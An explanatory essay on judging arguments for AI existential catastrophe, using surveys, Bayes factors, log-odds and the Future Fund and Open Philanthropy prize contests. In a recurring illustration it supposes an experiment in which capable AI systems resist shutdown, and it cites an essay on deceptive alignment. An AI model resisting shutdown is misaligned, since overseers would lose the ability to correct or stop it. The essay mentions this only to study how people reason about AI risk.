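# Whether the persuasiveness of arguments about AI catastrophe can be judged apart from the audience's priors

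## What it means to judge an argument about AI catastrophe

Researchers, companies and governments disagree about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss. The catastrophe claim is the statement that it will. People argue for and against this claim in books, talks and debates, but their arguments are hard to judge. Suppose two careful people listen to the same talk, one of whom already thinks a catastrophe fairly likely while the other thinks it close to impossible. Both follow every step and make no mistakes in logic, yet the first leaves much more worried and the second's view barely changes. It is unclear whether the argument was persuasive, or whether that question even has an answer unless the audience is specified.

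*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of an audience at Harvard University, taken before and after an event in March 2026. The event consisted of a talk by Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and a discussion in which Kestin put counterarguments to him. Among listeners who had known little about the topic, the average estimate of the risk rose by 12 percentage points. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered theirs. Both groups heard the same talk and discussion, though ten experts are too few to establish a trend.

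### A standard argument

AI Impacts, a research group best known for its surveys of AI researchers, has collected the main lines of reasoning for the catastrophe claim. The list in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* begins with an argument about "competent non-aligned agents". In plain words it runs as follows:

1. People will build AI systems that act as agents, which means that the systems pursue goals on their own.
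2. People will not work out how to give these systems goals compatible with human welfare.
3. The systems will be highly capable, because developers will build or select them for capability, and so they will gain the power to achieve their goals.
4. AI systems will therefore control most of the future and will steer it against the long-run welfare of humans.

A common objection is that the same reasoning seems to apply to corporations and other human groups, which also have their own goals and great power but have not ended humanity. Anyone who accepts the argument needs to explain why AI systems would be different.

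The conclusion was weaker in an earlier draft, AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, which ended with only "some chance" that the future goes against human welfare. A person who already puts the risk at 5% accepts that conclusion before hearing the argument, so there is nothing to convince them of. To accept the later version, they would have to raise their estimate most of the way to 100%.

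### Four meanings of "persuasive"

Someone who calls an argument about AI catastrophe persuasive may simply mean that it changes what people think or do. Researchers can measure this persuasive effect by surveying an audience before and after a talk. A poor argument can have a large persuasive effect if the speaker is confident or the audience is friendly. Kestin and Soares concede that some of their respondents may have felt social pressure to report a higher risk.

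A second meaning is argument strength, which is how much an argument should shift a rational hearer, regardless of how much it shifts people in practice. No survey measures this directly, and rational hearers may have different priors, so we still have to specify which hearer we mean.

In logic, judging an argument means asking whether it is valid and sound, and neither depends on who hears it. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and sound if the premises are also true. But nobody can yet check premises about AI systems that do not exist. For a person who is unsure of the premises, validity guarantees only that the conclusion is at least as probable as all the premises together. Suppose steps 1 to 3 are the premises and step 4 follows from them. A listener who gives 90% to step 1, 50% to step 2 if step 1 holds, and 60% to step 3 if both hold must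 give step 4 at least 27%. Another listener, whose probabilities for those steps are 50%, 10% and 30%, need only give it 1.5%. These numbers are invented, but they show how two people can agree that an argument is valid and still be committed to very different minimum probabilities for its conclusion.

Lastly, an argument may be persuasive because it changes what people do, such as how they vote, what they fund or which rules they support. Changing their beliefs may not be enough, since a speaker could convince an audience of the danger and still win few votes for a ban. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a September 2026 poll of 2,051 US adults. Most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but very few wanted to stop AI completely, since most also thought that the United States needed it to compete and that it could bring medical and scientific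 breakthroughs.

### Credence, odds and Bayes' theorem

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. The prior is their credence before hearing an argument or evidence, and the posterior is their credence afterwards. Odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 20% is odds of 1 to 4.

Bayes' theorem is the rule for moving from prior to posterior. It is simplest in odds:

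posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

The Bayes factor, also called the likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose capable AI systems resist shutdown in an experiment. A listener thinks this result had a 60% chance of occurring if the catastrophe claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false. The Bayes factor is 60 divided by 20, or 3.

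If this listener began at 15%, the prior odds were 15 to 85, or 3 to 17. Multiplying by 3 gives odds of 9 to 17, which is a probability of 9/26, or about 35%. A second listener who reads the experiment the same way but began at 1% goes from odds of 1 to 99 to odds of 3 to 99, or about 3%. The first listener has gained twenty percentage points and the second has gained two, though neither has been stubborn or gullible. Both multiply their odds by 3 only because they agree on the 60% and the 20%, and real listeners often disagree on such figures.

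### How far apart people start

AI Impacts also ran the newest large survey of AI researchers, asking its questions in December 2024 and publishing the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, the group invited 19,874 people who had published at leading AI venues in 2023 and analysed responses from 1,580. Their median estimate was 10%, double the 5% in the 2023 survey. About one in ten of those invited replied, and AI Impacts thinks the survey under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies.

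A median also doesn't show how widely answers vary. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% of the 1,321 answers to the same question in 2023 ran from 0% to 70%. Kauk then put the question to 241 language models, whose median was 10% and whose answers mostly fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. This narrow range may not be a neutral starting point. Kauk warns against reading it as an independent judgment, since the models probably echo what humans have published, including polls of experts.

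Professional forecasters usually use more precise definitions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) estimated the chance of mass death from AI, first assuming slow AI progress up to 2030 and then assuming rapid progress.

Pollsters mostly offer the public words instead of percentages. Public First questioned 2,064 US adults for Politico in mid-September 2026, and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives the American results. The firm also polled in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that across the six countries, between 55% and 65% of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity, while between 22% and 33% saw a very low risk or none. Later that month, Quinnipiac University's *The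 Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a possible threat to human survival. This doesn't show how likely they think extinction is, since a person can reasonably be concerned about a 1% chance of it.

| Who answered, and when | Outcome | Period or condition | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 (Portfolio) | Human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, caused by AI | No date | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
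| AI experts, May–June 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI-related catastrophe in which over 10% of people die within five years | By 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| Harvard audience before the talk, March 2026 (Kestin and Soares) | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No date; AI companies proceed largely unimpeded | Median in the 40–60% band |
| US adults, September 2026 (The Blaze) | AI destroys humanity | None reported | 17% "almost certainly", 20% significant risk, 26% moderate risk |

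Individ
uals' estimates differ more than those of these groups. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01%, for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. In odds, these are 1 to 9,999 and 999 to 1. Moving a person from the lower estimate to the higher would take a Bayes factor of about ten million, or about fifteen independent pieces of evidence with a factor of 3 each. However, according to the same work, people who give such numbers define "doom" differently.

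### When two numbers are a disagreement

Two people disagree about a probability only if they have in mind the same event, over the same period, on the same assumptions. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of deep learning, said in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate. The median researcher in the AI Impacts survey also said 10%, but may not share Hinton's opinion, because the survey question covered any future date and included permanent disempowerment as well as death. Every outcome that fits Hinton's description also fits the survey's, so anyone who gives his event a 10% chance must, to be consistent, give the survey's at least 10%, and should probably give it a good deal more.

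The word "catastrophe" is used even more broadly. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts put the chance of "catastrophic outcomes" within five years at 10% or more for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. The study could count financial losses above $100 billion as catastrophic, so its 10% figure has little to do with extinction.

The assumptions behind a probability estimate matter as much as the outcome it covers. Kestin and Soares told their audience to suppose that AI companies go largely unimpeded. Someone who expects governments to step in could answer 50% on that supposition and 10% without it, and contradict nobody. In the Forecasting Research Institute's two scenarios, the experts' median estimates of the risk by 2100 were 2% for slow progress and 10% for rapid progress. If two people accept those figures and treat the scenarios as the only possibilities,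 one who thinks rapid progress 80% likely should put the overall risk at 8.4%, while one who thinks it 10% likely should put it at 2.8%. They disagree only about how likely rapid progress is. The speed of progress is therefore a crux for them, meaning a question whose answer would change a person's credence in the catastrophe claim, and an argument about the goals of AI systems would not address their disagreement.

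Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also objects to how AI Impacts worded its extinction question. AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds that the group assigned variants of the question at random, one of them limited to the next hundred years, and that in 2023 the median answer to each was 5% or 10%. This is a fair reply to the worry that one odd phrase produced the result, but a weaker reply to the objection that raising extinction at all suggests the answer, because every variant raises it.

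The Forecasting Research Institute asked all its groups the same question, which was how likely it is that a single AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the general public 35%. The public was the least worried of the three groups, which would surprise most readers of the September polls.

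### The starting number and everything behind it

In the narrow sense, a prior is a hearer's starting estimate. In a wider sense, it also includes their background beliefs, their trust in particular sources, and the arguments they already know. The Harvard results suggest that the wider sense matters a great deal. Starting estimates did not significantly predict who would change their estimate, but familiarity with the topic did, even though familiar and unfamiliar respondents started with similar estimates. A plausible explanation is that an expert's estimate of 50% already takes the argument into account, unlike a newcomer's. These results come from a single event, and respondents rated their own familiarity.

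Whether a hearer accepts a step of an argument depends on what they already believe. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in AI and found two clusters of opinion, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Of the respondents, 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, which denies step 1 of the standard argument, and 35% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, which undercuts step 3. In addition, 63% had at most heard the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea behind step 3 that capable AI systems with very different goals would still share some intermediate goals, such as their own survival. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas. Field takes this as a reason to explain the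 concepts better, though it may equally be that people who are already worried read about them.

An argument's persuasiveness also depends on whom the hearer trusts. One of the ten arguments on AI Impacts' list is that many experts and forecasters give the catastrophe claim substantial credence. This is evidence to a hearer who trusts them, but it will barely move one who accepts the list's counterargument that none of these groups has shown skill at forecasting speculative events more than five years ahead.

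A listener's background beliefs also affect the Bayes factor. Another listener who hears about the shutdown experiment might also start at 15% but think of AI as a tool. This listener would see the result as an ordinary software fault, with a 25% chance of occurring if the catastrophe claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false. The Bayes factor would then be 1.25, and the posterior would be about 18% instead of 35%. Leaving the starting probability out of the calculation would therefore not remove the influence of the listener's other prior beliefs.

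People can judge arguments about AI catastrophe by several standards. The most obvious is how much an argument changes the probability its audience assigns to catastrophe. The Bayes factor is an attempt to measure an argument's strength independently of the audience's starting probability. Another standard is whether long discussion narrows the gap between skeptical and concerned forecasters. Philosophers have appealed to the verdict of an ideal audience, one that is better informed and fairer than any real one. A more practical test is whether the argument changes a decision. The most demanding standard is merit for every prior, which an argument has only if it is worth hearing whatever the hearer's prior and whatever the hearer has to decide.

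## Success as a change in the audience's probability

A simple way to judge an argument is to compare what an audience believes before and after hearing it. Someone chooses the audience, the claim and the size of change that counts, and the argument succeeds if the audience's credence changes by at least that much. In 2022 and 2023, two philanthropic funders ran contests based on this standard, offering large sums to people who could change the funders' estimates of the risk from AI.

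### The Future Fund prize

In September 2022 the Future Fund, a charitable fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, published *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*. The fund's beliefs about AI guided how it would allocate hundreds of millions of dollars, and it wanted outsiders to test them. One question was how likely it is that, if people develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070, humanity will go extinct or drastically curtail its future potential because it loses control of AGI. AGI here means AI that transforms the world as deeply as software able to do any human job for $25 an hour or less would.

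The starting answer was 15%, conditional on AGI arriving by 2070. This was the personal estimate of Nick Beckstead, who worked at the fund, and his colleagues did not necessarily share it. He gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2043 and a 60% chance by 2100, so his probability for 2070 was between the two. His probability that AGI would arrive by 2070 and lead to such a catastrophe was therefore between 3% and 9%.

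The fund promised $500,000 to anyone whose published analysis moved the 15% estimate down to 7% or up to 35%, and $1.5 million for moving it below 3% or above 75%. It set similar thresholds for the date of AGI. It also offered smaller prizes, including $200,000 for a new standard reference on one of the questions, which an author could win without moving any estimate past a threshold.

Entrants might well distrust these judges. The Future Fund conceded that people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on the problem might be unwilling to admit a mistake. It therefore planned for a separate panel of superforecasters, chosen by Good Judgment Inc., to independently review some of the most popular or nominated entries. If the panel thought an entry deserved one of the largest prizes and the fund had not awarded it one, the entrant could still receive $200,000 or more.

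FTX filed for bankruptcy before the December deadline. The fund's team resigned, and Beckstead wrote that the prizes would very probably never be paid out. People had already written essays for the contest, but nobody found out whether any of them would have won. LessWrong's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* lists some that argue in opposite directions, such as *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon* and *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*.

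### How much evidence the thresholds required

Each threshold can be converted into a Bayes factor by dividing its odds by the odds at the 15% starting point. The odds are 3 to 17 at 15% and 7 to 13 at 35%, so moving from 15% to 35% takes a Bayes factor of about 3.05, which was enough to win $500,000. Moving up to 75% takes a factor of 17. Moving down to 7% takes a factor of about 1/2.3, and moving down to 3% takes about 1/5.7.

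A skeptic therefore had the easier task. To win $500,000, a skeptic had to lower the estimate by 8 percentage points, while an entrant arguing for greater risk had to raise it by 20. The difference is smaller when measured in odds, where the required factors of 2.3 and 3.05 are fairly close. For the $1.5 million prizes, the gap is wide on either measure.

All of these figures depend on starting at 15%. A person who starts at 0.1% needs a Bayes factor of about 540 to reach 35%, equivalent to nearly six independent pieces of evidence with a factor of 3 each. Beckstead needed roughly one. The same person would meet the condition for the largest downward prize, a probability below 3%, without reading anything.

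This would have been awkward for the second jury, because the announcement promised to recognise an entry that "sufficiently shifted the superforecasters' credences" without defining "sufficiently". Suppose a superforecaster on the jury had started at 0.1%. An essay would have had to multiply their odds by 540 to bring them to 35%, or by about 250 to raise their probability by 20 points. If the jury had instead required only the factor of 3.05 that was enough for Beckstead, an essay could have passed by moving this person to 0.3%.

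Yonatan Cale, who commented on the announcement, set up a small contest of his own. He thought humanity was "almost certainly doomed", at perhaps 80% or more, and offered up to $100 in total to anyone who could bring him into line with the fund's views, for instance by getting his estimate of the risk from AGI down to 35% or lower. If he started at 80%, his odds would have to fall by a factor of about 7.4. The fund's contest also used 35% as a threshold, but an essay that raised Beckstead's estimate to that level would not have helped to lower Cale's.

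### The same evidence in percentage points

The table shows what a Bayes factor of 3 does to people with different priors.

| Prior | Posterior | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.2 |
| 5% | 13.6% | 8.6 |
| 15% | 34.6% | 19.6 |
| 50% | 75% | 25 |
| 90% | 96.4% | 6.4 |

Everyone in the table has responded correctly to evidence of the same strength. But if a researcher ranked these five people by how many percentage points they moved, the person who started at 50% would seem more than a hundred times as persuadable as the person who started at 0.1%. No argument could raise a person who started at 90% by 20 points, because only 10 points remain.

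The prior at which an argument produces the largest rise follows from a short calculation. Let *o* be the prior odds and *K* the Bayes factor, with *K* greater than 1. The prior probability is *o*/(1 + *o*) and the posterior is *Ko*/(1 + *Ko*). Subtracting the first from the second and simplifying gives

rise = (*K* − 1) / (1/*o* + *Ko* + *K* + 1)

Only the terms 1/*o* and *Ko* depend on the prior. Their product is always *K*, so their sum is smallest, and the rise largest, when they are equal, at prior odds of *o* = 1/√*K*. For a Bayes factor of 3, this is a prior of about 37%, which rises 27 points to 63%. For a factor of 17, it is a prior of about 20%, which rises 61 points. Beckstead's 15% was close to this, and a factor of 17 would have raised it by 60 points.

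The same formula covers arguments against the catastrophe claim, for which *K* is less than 1. They have their largest effect on people who start above 50%. A factor of 1/3 takes someone from 63% to 37%, but lowers someone at 5% by only about 3 points.

This complicates comparisons between audiences. The average newcomer at the Harvard event raised their estimate by 12 points. For a person who started at 50%, that rise corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 1.6. Evidence of the same strength would raise a person who started at 5% by only about 3 points, and researchers who surveyed such people might conclude that the talk had failed.

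One reader of Beckstead's announcement suggested that the fund meet the winners in person and double their prize if they could shift its credences by as much again, measuring the shift "in bayesian terms, not % difference". Another gave an example in which the first shift is from 90% to 99%, so an equal second shift ends at about 99.91%. Both shifts multiply the odds by 11, but the first is a rise of 9 percentage points and the second a rise of less than 1.

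### Thresholds, and the proposal to pay per bit

Even with a single judge and a known prior, a threshold can treat equally good arguments unequally. Nuño Sempere raised this in the comments on the Future Fund announcement. Suppose two independent essays each have a Bayes factor of 2. The first takes Beckstead from 15% to 26%, short of the threshold, and the second takes him from 26% to 41%, past it. On a strict reading, the second author wins $500,000 and the first wins nothing, but the first would have won instead if he had read the essays in the other order.

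Sempere was also concerned about essays that cancel each other out. Suppose one essay multiplies Beckstead's odds by 4 and another multiplies them by 1/4. If he reads the first one first, he rises to 41% and its author meets the condition for a prize. The second essay then returns him to 15%, so its author doesn't meet a condition. In the reverse order, he first falls to 4%, and only the skeptical author meets a condition. If he reads both before settling on an estimate, neither author does.

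The fund had partly anticipated this. Its rules let it award, at its discretion, intermediate prizes for intermediate changes in probability and partial credit for several entries that together crossed a threshold. Neither rule helps authors whose arguments cancel each other out.

Sempere's alternative was to reward every shift in proportion to its size, for example at a fixed price per bit. The natural way to count bits here is in log-odds, using the base-2 logarithm of the odds. Doubling or halving the odds is then a change of one bit, and the bits from independent pieces of evidence add up. Two essays that each double the odds are worth one bit each, whichever is read first. Sempere named no price, but about $310,000 per bit would match the fund's offer for moving Beckstead to 35%.

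| Change from 15% to | Prize offered | Size of change | Payment at $310,000 per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $1.5 million | 2.5 bits | $780,000 |
| 7% | $500,000 | 1.2 bits | $380,000 |
| 35% | $500,000 | 1.6 bits | $500,000 |
| 75% | $1.5 million | 4.1 bits | $1.27 million |

Sempere thought that payment per bit would also encourage honesty. When the prize depends on crossing a threshold, an author who knows of evidence on both sides has a reason to leave one side out. If the fund pays for each shift, the author can present both sides and earn something for each. Authors might also prefer a guaranteed payment for moving the judge a tenth of the way over a one-in-ten chance of the full prize.

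The fund said it would reward only large changes because they would have clearer consequences for its work and be easier to recognise. Owen Cotton-Barratt, another commenter, argued that a small shift is worth disproportionately little to someone making decisions. He suggested basing the total prize money on the combined change from all entries, then dividing it among the entrants. Sempere agreed that large shifts might be much more valuable, but thought what a funder values most is a separate question from what it should pay for, and that paying for information is harder to distort than paying for changed minds.

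Paying per bit solves the problem of order for independent arguments, but many arguments about AI overlap. If two authors make the same point, the judge updates on whichever essay comes first and the other author earns nothing. Oddly, moving a judge from 0.1% to 0.2% would cost $310,000, the same as moving one from 50% to 67%, because each is a one-bit change in log-odds. The payment may also still depend on which judge reads the essay, since people can disagree about the Bayes factor as well as the prior.

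### Arguments that leave the estimate where it was

A standard based on change gives no credit to an argument that confirms what its audience already thinks. In the same comments, Charlie Dougherty wanted a prize for work that gave the fund better reasons for its existing view. He compared the contest to journals that prefer new claims to confirmations. Someone else pointed out that such work could make the fund's estimates less likely to change later, which might affect its decisions. For instance, the fund could spend more of its money now if it expected to learn less in future.

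Beckstead replied that rewarding resilience would have made the contest harder to explain. He also thought the best way to make his views more robust was to see the best case for quite different ones. This is a reasonable approach for a funder, but it means the contest could not measure argument strength in general, because an excellent argument that the probability is 15% may not move someone who already believes it is 15%.

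A related worry was that a flimsy argument might produce a larger shift than a careful one. One reader asked how much weight the judges would give to plausibility and soundness. The organisers answered that these would be "inputs into how much our subjective probabilities change". In other words, they trusted themselves to be moved only by good arguments. If they were right, how much an argument persuaded them would reflect its strength, at least for people with their prior and background beliefs. The contest's only means of checking this was the superforecasters.

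### One judge and his hidden cruxes

Guy Raveh objected that it was "kinda weird and unproductive" to offer so much for changing one person's views, when the fund could have looked for arguments that would persuade many people. He also asked whether Beckstead controlled all of the fund's money, since otherwise an entrant should have to convince the other managers too. The Future Fund had already said in its announcement that it did not expect others to treat its judgments as authoritative, and that it was focusing on its own probabilities because this would help it learn the most. That answers his first objection if the aim is to improve the fund's decisions, but it doesn't address his point about the other managers. The result would also be of little use to someone who wants to know whether an essay persuades anyone else.

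Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, described the difficulty from an entrant's side. He had begun writing a case for a higher risk but could not tell whether he was addressing Beckstead's main uncertainties. He assumed they had read most of the same arguments, so their disagreement probably came from some other belief, a crux that he could not see.

Beckstead pointed him to a report by the researcher Joe Carlsmith, which breaks the case for catastrophe into premises and gives each a probability. Beckstead found these probabilities reasonable, though he thought the final figure was perhaps somewhat low. He said he would probably change his estimate if someone persuaded him that the probabilities of the premises should be much higher or lower.

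This gave entrants a list of premises to attack, but not the probability Beckstead assigned to each. Suppose his 15% was the product of the probabilities of several premises. To reach 35%, the product had to grow by a factor of 2.33. A premise he already put above 43% could not raise it that much alone, even if he became certain of it. An entrant could spend three months defending such a premise, convince him of it completely, and still not win the prize.

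Zach Stein-Perlman agreed with Habryka and added that he thought there were decisive reasons for a higher estimate. Another commenter, Michael St. Jules, asked why Stein-Perlman could not write a persuasive argument without knowing the cruxes if the reasons were decisive. Stein-Perlman replied that he could, with a great deal of work, but that it would mostly repeat evidence that Beckstead already knew and found less convincing than Stein-Perlman did. He said he would therefore have to imagine every possible reason for their disagreement and respond to each.

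The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist wanted evidence that the fund could be persuaded at all. Outside experts had already reviewed some of the reports Beckstead relied on for his AGI dates, and several had been critical. The economist Dietrich Vollrath had put the chance of explosive economic growth at "Like 0% low". Tom Davidson, who wrote the reports, answered that he had responded to each review and that the reviewers were more positive than the quotations suggested. Some had objected to the precision of his estimates without saying they were too high or too low. An outsider would have to read all of this to decide whether the critics had failed to make a good case or the audience had not listened, since the estimate could have stayed the same either way.

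Cale also saw a risk that entrants would guess wrongly about what the fund believed, nobody would win, and the fund would take the unclaimed $1.5 million as strong evidence that it had been right. That conclusion would be justified only if a good argument, had one existed, would probably have reached the fund and addressed its actual reasons.

### The Open Philanthropy contest

The successor contest dealt with some of these complaints. *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) launched it in March 2023 on behalf of Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. The contest offered $225,000 in six prizes of between $25,000 and $50,000 (Open Philanthropy, 2023). Essays could address the probability of AGI by 2043 or the probability of an existential catastrophe from loss of control, given AGI by 2070. On the second question,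 the panel's credences ranged from about 5% to about 50%.

There were no thresholds. The judges based 67% of an essay's score on how far it uncovered considerations that changed their beliefs, and 33% on how far it clarified the underlying concepts. An essay could therefore beat another that had changed the judges' beliefs more. For example, with invented marks out of ten, an essay that scored 5 for changing beliefs and 2 for clarifying concepts would total about 4.0 and lose to one that scored 3 and 8, which would total about 4.7. Identifying a crux also counted as a contribution under the rules, even if nobody's probability changed.

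The same essay would move panelists with different priors by different amounts. An essay with a Bayes factor of 3 would raise the panelist at 5% by about 9 points and the panelist at 50% by 25. An essay with a factor of 1/3 would lower them by about 3 points and 25 points, respectively. Open Philanthropy did not say how panelists should measure a change in their beliefs. If they used percentage points, the most worried panelist would have registered far more change than the least worried one, even if the two agreed completely about the evidence.

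Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reported 135 submissions. The two first prizes went to an essay on what financial markets imply about the arrival of AGI and to one arguing that human evolution is not evidence for a sudden break between an AI system's abilities and its good behaviour. The other winners included *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* and *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. A separate $75,000 went to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament in which forecasters tried to persuade one another about existential risks. Open Philanthropy considered the tournament's results the best recent challenge to its own views on AI.

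The winning essays were not necessarily the ones that moved the judges furthest. Schukraft gave no before-and-after figures. He wrote that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning essays, and that they sometimes liked an entry for arguing crisply for a conclusion they rejected. He could also "easily imagine a different panel of judges reasonably selecting a different set of winners".

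### What an anonymous panel prevents

Open Philanthropy kept its panelists' names secret so that entrants would not tailor their work too closely to one person's beliefs. An entrant trying to persuade Beckstead could read everything he had written and look for the premise he held most loosely. An essay aimed at that premise might win without being of much use to anyone else. Anonymity makes this harder, and with several judges, an argument that exploits one person's unusual belief should do less well.

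Entrants could still write for the panel as a group, because Open Philanthropy told them that its published work on AI broadly represented the panel's views and gave them the range of the judges' credences. An argument that would matter only to someone outside that range, who started far below 5% or far above 50%, had little chance of winning. Secrecy also made Habryka's problem worse, because entrants could no longer ask a judge what would change their mind.

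The philosopher David Thorstad had asked the Future Fund for judges who were less worried about AI, and now asked Open Philanthropy for a broader panel. Schukraft replied that the organisers had considered outside judges but decided against them, because the purpose was to update Open Philanthropy's own thinking and an outsider would find it harder to represent its point of view. He shared the concern about groupthink and admitted that the panel might miss an excellent point from someone whose style and standards of reasoning were unfamiliar.

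Commenters on Open Philanthropy's announcement disagreed about this. One argued that outside judges would only reward arguments that Open Philanthropy did not find compelling, which would not inform its work. Another asked whether the goal was to produce arguments that Open Philanthropy finds compelling or arguments that are compelling. The contest could test only whether Open Philanthropy found them compelling. Outside judges would have made the result less dependent on one organisation's beliefs, but those judges would have had their own priors. A panel that included people who put the probability at 0.1% might have chosen different winners, even if all its members agreed on the strength of every piece of evidence.

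## The Bayes factor as a measure that leaves out the prior

Panelists who start at 0.1% and 50% will not agree on how many percentage points an essay should shift their estimates, but they may agree on its Bayes factor. This suggests judging an argument by its estimated Bayes factor, regardless of the audience's priors.

### Turing's factor and Good's weight of evidence

The idea comes from wartime codebreaking. In *Weight of Evidence*, Good, a statistician who worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley, recalls that Turing used the Bayes factor in 1941 under the name "factor in favour", without mentioning Bayes' theorem. When Good pointed out the connection, Turing said "I suppose so".

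The codebreakers combined many small clues by adding logarithms, as in the proposal to pay per bit. Turing called the base-10 unit a ban, after Banbury, where printers produced the team's stationery. A deciban is a tenth of a ban and corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 5/4. Good thought this was about the smallest weight of evidence a person can perceive. One bit is about three decibans.

He defines the weight of evidence as the logarithm of the Bayes factor, which leaves out the prior. In a criminal trial, for example, the weight of a piece of evidence can depend only on how probable the evidence is if the accused is guilty and how probable it is if the accused is innocent, not on the jury's initial belief in guilt. He also requires that the final probability of guilt depend only on the initial probability and the weight of the evidence. The weight must therefore increase with the ratio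 of the evidence's probability given guilt to its probability given innocence, and depend on nothing else. For weights to add up, as they do on a pair of scales, they must be logarithms of that ratio.

One of his examples is a die that is either fair or loaded so that it lands on 6 a third of the time. Rolling a 6 is twice as probable with the loaded die, so it has a Bayes factor of 2 in favour of loading. Any other number has a factor of 4/5. Two gamblers who disagree completely about whether the casino cheats would still have to accept both figures.

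Turing also found that the expected Bayes factor in favour of a false claim is exactly 1. In the shutdown experiment described earlier, resistance had a 60% chance if the claim was true and a 20% chance if it was false, which gives a factor of 3. Compliance then had chances of 40% and 80%, which gives a factor of 1/2. If the claim is false, the expected factor is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1/2, or 1. A listener who would triple their odds after seeing resistance must therefore be willing to halve them after seeing compliance, whatever their prior. Someone who would raise their odds after either result is making a mistake, because under Turing's rule the two factors can't both exceed 1.

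The prior is often the hardest part to settle. Good notes that the initial probability of guilt is much smaller if jurors think of the accused as a random person in the world than if they know he lives in the village where the crime took place. A similar problem arises with AI. In the LessWrong forum post *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, Zoellner started from a prior of 13%, taken from the prediction market Manifold, and asked readers not to dispute it. One reader agreed that the arguments for doom were incomplete or bad, but thought the arguments for survival were no better. This reader started near 50% because no species had ever created something smarter than itself, so there was nothing to compare it with.

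Zoellner thought the weak arguments together provided one bit of evidence. If this reader had agreed, Zoellner would have moved from 13% to 23% and the reader from 50% to 67%. Their final estimates would still be far apart, but the Bayes factor would show that they agreed about the strength of the arguments, because it leaves out the prior.

### Conviction and force

*A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2006) applies Bayesian probability to everyday arguments. Hahn and Oaksford distinguish how convinced a person ends up from the argument's force, meaning how much it changed the person's mind. The Bayes factor is one measure of force they mention. The distinction explains what is wrong with "God exists, because God exists". The argument is valid, and a believer who hears it will end up highly convinced of its conclusion, but its Bayes factor is 1, so it changes nobody's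 mind.

They accept that people with different priors will often end up with different beliefs. But such people should still agree on which of two arguments is stronger, unless they also disagree about the reasons given. If this is right, a skeptic and a worried person could rank all the arguments about AI risk in the same order.

Much of their evidence comes from arguments from ignorance, which textbooks usually treat as fallacies. "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't" is a poor argument, but "This drug is safe, because nobody has found any side effects" can be a good one if researchers ran proper tests. The two arguments have similar forms, so logic alone doesn't explain the difference. On the Bayesian account, the strength of such an argument depends on how likely the search was to find something if there was something to find.

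The same test works for the familiar argument that AI has not caused a catastrophe so far and therefore won't. Someone might think there was a 95% chance of reaching the present without a catastrophe even if one is coming. If none is coming, the chance was 100%, so the Bayes factor is 0.95, which lowers a prior of 15% to about 14.4%. The argument is very weak, though not worthless, and it would be equally weak for someone who started at 50%.

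Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, tested whether people respond to the features that matter on this account. They gave 73 students and staff at Cardiff University short dialogues on four topics, such as whether privatising public transport is beneficial. In each dialogue, one character tried to strengthen the other's belief. The researchers varied three things:

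- whether the argument was positive or negative;
- whether the source was reliable, for instance a research body instead of passers-by in a television street interview;
- whether the listener in the dialogue was already "fairly convinced" or only "sort of believed" the claim.

Participants rated how convinced the listener should now be, from 0 to 10. The average rating was 5.58 for arguments from reliable sources and 3.21 for those from unreliable ones. Positive arguments averaged 4.53 and negative ones 4.27. The average was 4.47 when the listener's initial belief was stronger and 4.32 when it was weaker.

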